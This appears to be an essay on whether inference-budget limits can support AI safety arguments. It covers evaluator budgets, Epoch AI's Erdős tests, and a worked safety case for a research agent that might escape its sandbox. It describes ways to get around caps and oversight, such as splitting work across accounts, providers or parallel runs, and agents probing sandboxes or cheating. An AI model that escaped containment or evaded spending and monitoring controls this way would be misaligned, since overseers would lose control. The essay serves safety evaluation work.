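How much a provider can learn about a customer's work depends on how the customer reaches the model. Almost half of Anthropic's sales go through cloud marketplaces, and Amazon, for example, has told customers of its Bedrock service that the models' developers cannot see their prompts. Some firms negotiate contracts under which the provider keeps no record of their requests. A customer can also split a suspicious project among several accounts or providers, so that each one handles only a harmless part.

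Even a complete record may be hard to interpret. A security firm searching its own software for flaws sends much the same requests as a criminal searching someone else's. To tell them apart, providers can check customers before granting access. The Vanguard USA reports that OpenAI, for instance, offers its GPT-6 Cyber model to customers of a programme called Daybreak Red. Such checks work against customers with bad intentions but are less useful when an honest customer's agent starts to cheat. The provider sees the agent's commands but often can't tell what the customer has authorised or what the commands do inside the customer's systems.

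Providers also have a reason to be lenient, because closing a billion-dollar account by mistake would be extremely expensive. No provider can intervene when a firm downloads an open model and runs it on its own or rented chips. The firm can then remove the safeguards and spend as much as it likes.

Supervision comes closest to replacing a budget limit when firms use a model on the developer's own servers. The developer can see unusual effort as it happens and stop it without the customer's agreement. Nobody outside the developer can do the same when the developer uses its own models. Supervision works less well for firms that buy through a marketplace, where it depends on how closely the cloud company watches. Firms that run open models have only their own staff, insurers and lawyers to restrain them.

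## What a safety argument can take from a budget limit

Since supervision can't yet replace a budget limit, a safety argument may have to rely partly on one. How far it can do so depends on exactly what it claims. "AI agents run on budgets" could mean any of the following:

- Most deployments stop early.
- No deployment of this model can use more than B, where B is a stated amount of effort, such as a billion tokens.
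- This particular deployment can't use more than B.

### What each claim can support

A random sample can show that most deployments stop early. If an auditor checks 1,000 deployments and all of them stay below B, the auditor can be 95% confident that at most 0.3% of all deployments exceed it. That is good enough for forecasting everyday accidents. But 0.3% of 10 million deployments is 30,000, and the highest spenders could be among them. The sample therefore can't rule out a catastrophe caused by a very large effort.

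To argue that nobody can use a model for a task that needs more than B, a developer would have to run the model only on servers it controls, apply the limit to every account, and stop anyone from copying the weights. A sample can't prove that every deployment stays below B, because a single exception would make the claim false. A developer that publishes its weights can't make this argument, and neither can the leading laboratories while their own staff have unlimited use.

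It is easier to prove that one deployment can't exceed its budget, B. The evidence would be a reliable meter, a test that the agent stops at B, and a list of the people who can raise the limit. This evidence doesn't support any conclusion about another firm that uses the same model.

Even a perfectly enforced limit doesn't rule out harm an agent can cause for less than B. By the rough estimate given earlier, each agent in the Hugging Face attack used about $170 of tokens in three days, so a $300 limit per agent would not have stopped the attack. A safety argument also needs tests of what the agent can do within its budget, and preferably somewhat beyond it.

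### What a $300 limit missed

Epoch AI's mathematics tests show how much of an agent's ability a test with an ordinary budget can miss. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test that uses 68 of the hundreds of problems posed by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of Erdős's problems, picked ones that were still open in August 2026 and that he considered especially important and difficult. An agent must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Each model got one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

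GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and four other models solved none. Epoch AI then made more attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and some changes to the agent's set-up, and the total rose to five. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original run. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, give the cost of every solution:

| Problem | Attempts that solved it | Cost of each solution |
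|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

On the last three problems, the cheapest solution cost between 1.2 and 2.1 times the limit. If these had been attacks on power grids instead of proofs, a tester with $300 per attempt would have reported that the agent couldn't carry them out, but a deployer with $700 per attempt could have succeeded with some luck.

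Evaluators also need to run an agent on the same problem several times. If an agent solves a problem one time in three, an evaluator must run it eight times to have at least a 95% chance of seeing it succeed. Three failures are weak evidence that an agent can't solve a problem, because even an agent that succeeds 63% of the time will fail three times in a row about once in 20. Epoch AI made 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems, or about three each, without solving any.

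These results don't isolate the effect of the budget, since Epoch AI also varied the set-up and the number of attempts. That hardly matters for a safety test, because a rich deployer can also change the set-up and try again.

By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from the mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI released in October. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI did better because of its unreleased model or because of greater effort.

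### Who holds the cap

Most deployers set a cap to save money, and under the stopping rule they will raise it when a task is worth more. Such a cap therefore fails when the stakes are highest. Epoch AI's tests are a harmless example. The $300 limit made the comparison between models fair, but Epoch AI exceeded it because any solution would interest mathematicians. A safety argument that relied on the $300 limit would have failed.

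A provider can enforce a cap even when the task is valuable, because its servers can refuse the next request. But the provider earns more by raising the cap, and a customer whose task is worth $100 million can offer a lot for an exception. The cap is more reliable if the provider has promised a regulator or an insurer that it will make no exceptions.

A contract or a law could also set the limit, but a fine may be too small to enforce it. Suppose the fine for exceeding the cap is $1 million, the maximum under California's SB 53, and the deployer has a 50% chance of getting caught, so the expected fine is $500,000. Leaving aside the cost of compute, a deployer with $100 million at stake will break the rule whenever more effort adds over half a percentage point to the chance of success. Requiring providers and data centres to refuse the extra work would be more effective.

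A laboratory that runs its own model is both provider and deployer, but it can still give control of the cap to staff outside the research team. An embedded evaluator with access to the meter could report any increase.

The software that tracks an agent's spending can be wrong. OpenAI hadn't published GPT-6 Astra's prices when Epoch AI tested it, so the software used an older model's prices, which were about half as high. Adamczewski and Bloom explain that attempts that stopped at an apparent $300 had actually spent $545 to $572. One attempt solved problem 1 for $405, and they left it out of the score. The error may also have changed the agent's behaviour, because the agent could see its remaining budget and paced its work accordingly. A token cap would have avoided the error, and unlike a dollar cap, it wouldn't allow more work when prices fall.

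### The greatest expected load

Engineers rate a bridge for the heaviest load they expect it to carry, because a bridge that can hold the median car may still collapse under a lorry. The essay *We need a science of evals* compares AI testing with ordinary product testing. Manufacturers bend shoes repeatedly to check for wear, and test aeroplanes even more rigorously for fatigue, flexibility and the effects of temperature and humidity. But AI evaluators can't yet make confident statements about the most a model can do. In one of the essay's examples, Microsoft used a new prompting technique to narrowly beat the score of Google's Gemini Ultra on a standard test, days after Google's result.

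The comparison with bridges probably understates the problem because an agent, unlike a lorry on a bridge, may keep looking for a flaw in its sandbox while it has money left.

The EU's code for developers of the most capable models defines something like a greatest expected load for one kind of attacker. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) describes "non-state external threats" as operations by the equivalent of about ten experienced security professionals, who spend several months and up to €1 million on a target. At the average of about $10 per run that AISI reported, €1 million would pay for roughly 100,000 hacking runs. If a developer tested its defences with a few dozen such runs, the test would be far below that load. Governments are outside this definition and could spend much more.

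### How evaluators set their budgets

The code also requires developers to run tests that bring out a model's full abilities. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the tests must match what potential misusers could do and how the developer expects people to use the model. One suggested method is to adjust the compute available during the test. The institute found examples in developers' reports, including flexible token limits in hacking tests and five attempts per question in some tests related to weapons of mass destruction. A rich deployer could afford far more than five attempts.

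Ord recommends that regulators consider judging models by what they can do with large inference budgets. Otherwise, rules based on training compute might not cover a model trained with 10^24 operations, even if 10,000 times the usual inference let it perform like one trained with 10^27.

The best-documented limits are those used in hacking tests by AISI and its partner Irregular.

| Test | Limit per run | Were results still improving at the limit? |
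|---|---|---|
| AISI's measurements of time horizons | 2.5 million tokens | Yes |
| AISI's tests with larger budgets | 50 million tokens | Yes, for all ten models |
| Irregular's tests | 1,000 rounds | Yes, especially for newer models |
| AISI's simulated corporate network, as reported by McFadyen and colleagues | 100 million tokens | Yes, for three of five models |

None of these limits is an upper bound on what the models can do. AISI keeps the 2.5-million-token limit because without it, models succeed so often that their time horizons can't be calculated. A low limit also makes progress look slower than it is. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

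Many evaluators don't publish their budgets. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites an audit of well-known agent benchmarks, which found that the papers disclosed almost nothing about inference costs. Without that information, readers can't tell whether an agent failed because it lacked the ability or because it ran out of budget.

Irregular has proposed reporting the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. In Epoch AI's original run with GPT-6 Astra, this was roughly $10,000. For a dangerous task, this figure would be more useful than a pass or fail because it would indicate which deployers could afford the task. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance over a wide range of budgets. These results indicate what different users could do, from poorly funded criminals to rich organisations.

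### A safety case for a research agent

Suppose a laboratory wants an agent to look for cheaper ways to train models, and the main danger is that the agent will break out of its sandbox. A safety case with a budget limit could make these statements:

1. The agent can't break out with 10 billion tokens or fewer.
2. The project can't use more than 10 billion tokens. The total includes every agent on the project, every retry, and any other agent that reads the project's notes.
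3. The security team holds the limit. The servers refuse further requests once the project reaches it, and neither the researchers nor the agent can alter the meter.
4. In tests with up to 100 billion tokens, the same model tried to break out and failed.
5. The approval lapses if the laboratory raises the limit, changes the model or gives the agent new tools.

At Erdil's estimated rate, 14 agents would use 10 billion tokens in a week. Those tokens would cost about $5,600 at Ramp's October price, so each test with 100 billion tokens would cost about $56,000.

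The testers instruct the agents to escape, as OpenAI did before it resumed training, and increase the budget in steps from 1 billion to 100 billion tokens. They record partial progress, such as finding a flaw or running code outside the sandbox, because they couldn't tell from failed escapes alone whether the agents were getting closer.

McFadyen and colleagues provide a way to check whether progress has levelled off. They subtract the score at half the budget from the score at the full budget and divide by log₁₀ 2, which gives the gain per tenfold increase in tokens. They call growth weak when the result is below one percentage point. If average progress towards an escape rose from 20% to 21% over the last doubling, the result would be about 3.3 points, so the agents would still be improving. The laboratory would then have to test at higher budgets or choose a lower limit.

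Thirty tests at the highest budget would cost about $1.7 million. If none succeeded, the true success rate could still be almost 10%, because an agent with that rate would fail all 30 tests about 5% of the time. The deployed agent isn't instructed to escape, so its risk should be lower, but the tests can't show by how much. The laboratory would therefore also need evidence that its monitoring and containment work.

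The laboratory should decide in advance what happens when researchers ask for more tokens. Raising the limit to 30 billion tokens would stay within the tested range but reduce the safety margin from tenfold to about threefold. The security team could allow this after reviewing the results with an outside evaluator. For a larger increase, the laboratory would pause the project until it had run new tests at ten times the new limit. If the agent continued past its limit, the laboratory would stop the project and investigate.

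METR's (2025) template for developers' safety frameworks includes safety margins and specific points at which developers must test again. The size of the margin is a matter of judgement. A tenfold margin would have covered every solution in Epoch AI's mathematics tests, where the most expensive solution cost 4.6 times the limit. A new model needs new tests even if the limit stays the same, because newer models generally make better use of large budgets.

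### Cost, forecasts and parallel runs

Tests at the highest budgets are expensive. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), rising compute costs are putting pressure on evaluators, and some now have much less time to study a model before its release. Laboratories could pay for the compute, but that can't always make up for the lost time, because a single attempt at a task can take days. The longest successful attempt on an Erdős problem took 84 hours.

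Even a laboratory might find it too expensive to test the largest efforts. If a deployment could use $1 million of compute, 30 tests at up to ten times that amount would cost up to $300 million. A laboratory that couldn't afford this would have to lower the limit, accept a weaker safety case, or forecast the results from cheaper runs.

Forecasts of agents' progress can be too high or too low. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measured progress on budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens using Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Drawing ten times as many independent answers adds exactly 400 points, because the best answer is ten times as likely to be in the larger batch as in the smaller one. Several agents gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in budget when budgets were small, but across the four benchmarks combined, all of them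 gained less than that at the largest budgets. A straight line through the small-budget results would therefore have predicted too much progress.

That mistake might make a laboratory too cautious, but forecasting too little success is more dangerous. On AISI's simulated network, an evaluator who counted only complete attacks at budgets below 30 million tokens would have forecast no successes. AISI is developing ways to predict results at high budgets from runs at lower budgets. It also wants to define the smallest budget at which a test is informative, by checking whether more compute still lets the model solve harder tasks. Until such methods are reliable, evaluators can use forecasts to help decide where to test, but they still need to run the tests.

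A deployer can also get around a cap on each run by starting many runs. If one run has a 1% chance of completing a dangerous task, 300 independent runs have a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. Splitting the work helps less when a task requires a large minimum number of tokens, unless the agents share notes, as they did on a message board in the Hugging Face attack. With a cap of 50 million tokens each, the roughly 1,200 agents on that board could have used about 60 billion tokens in total.

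The safety case above avoids this problem by applying the limit to the whole project. A laboratory can do that for its own agents, but a provider may not know which of its customers' runs belong to the same project. If a customer divides a project among several providers, each provider could enforce its own cap without limiting the project's total. A regulator could enforce a limit on the total only if the providers shared their records and could tell which accounts belonged to the same customer.
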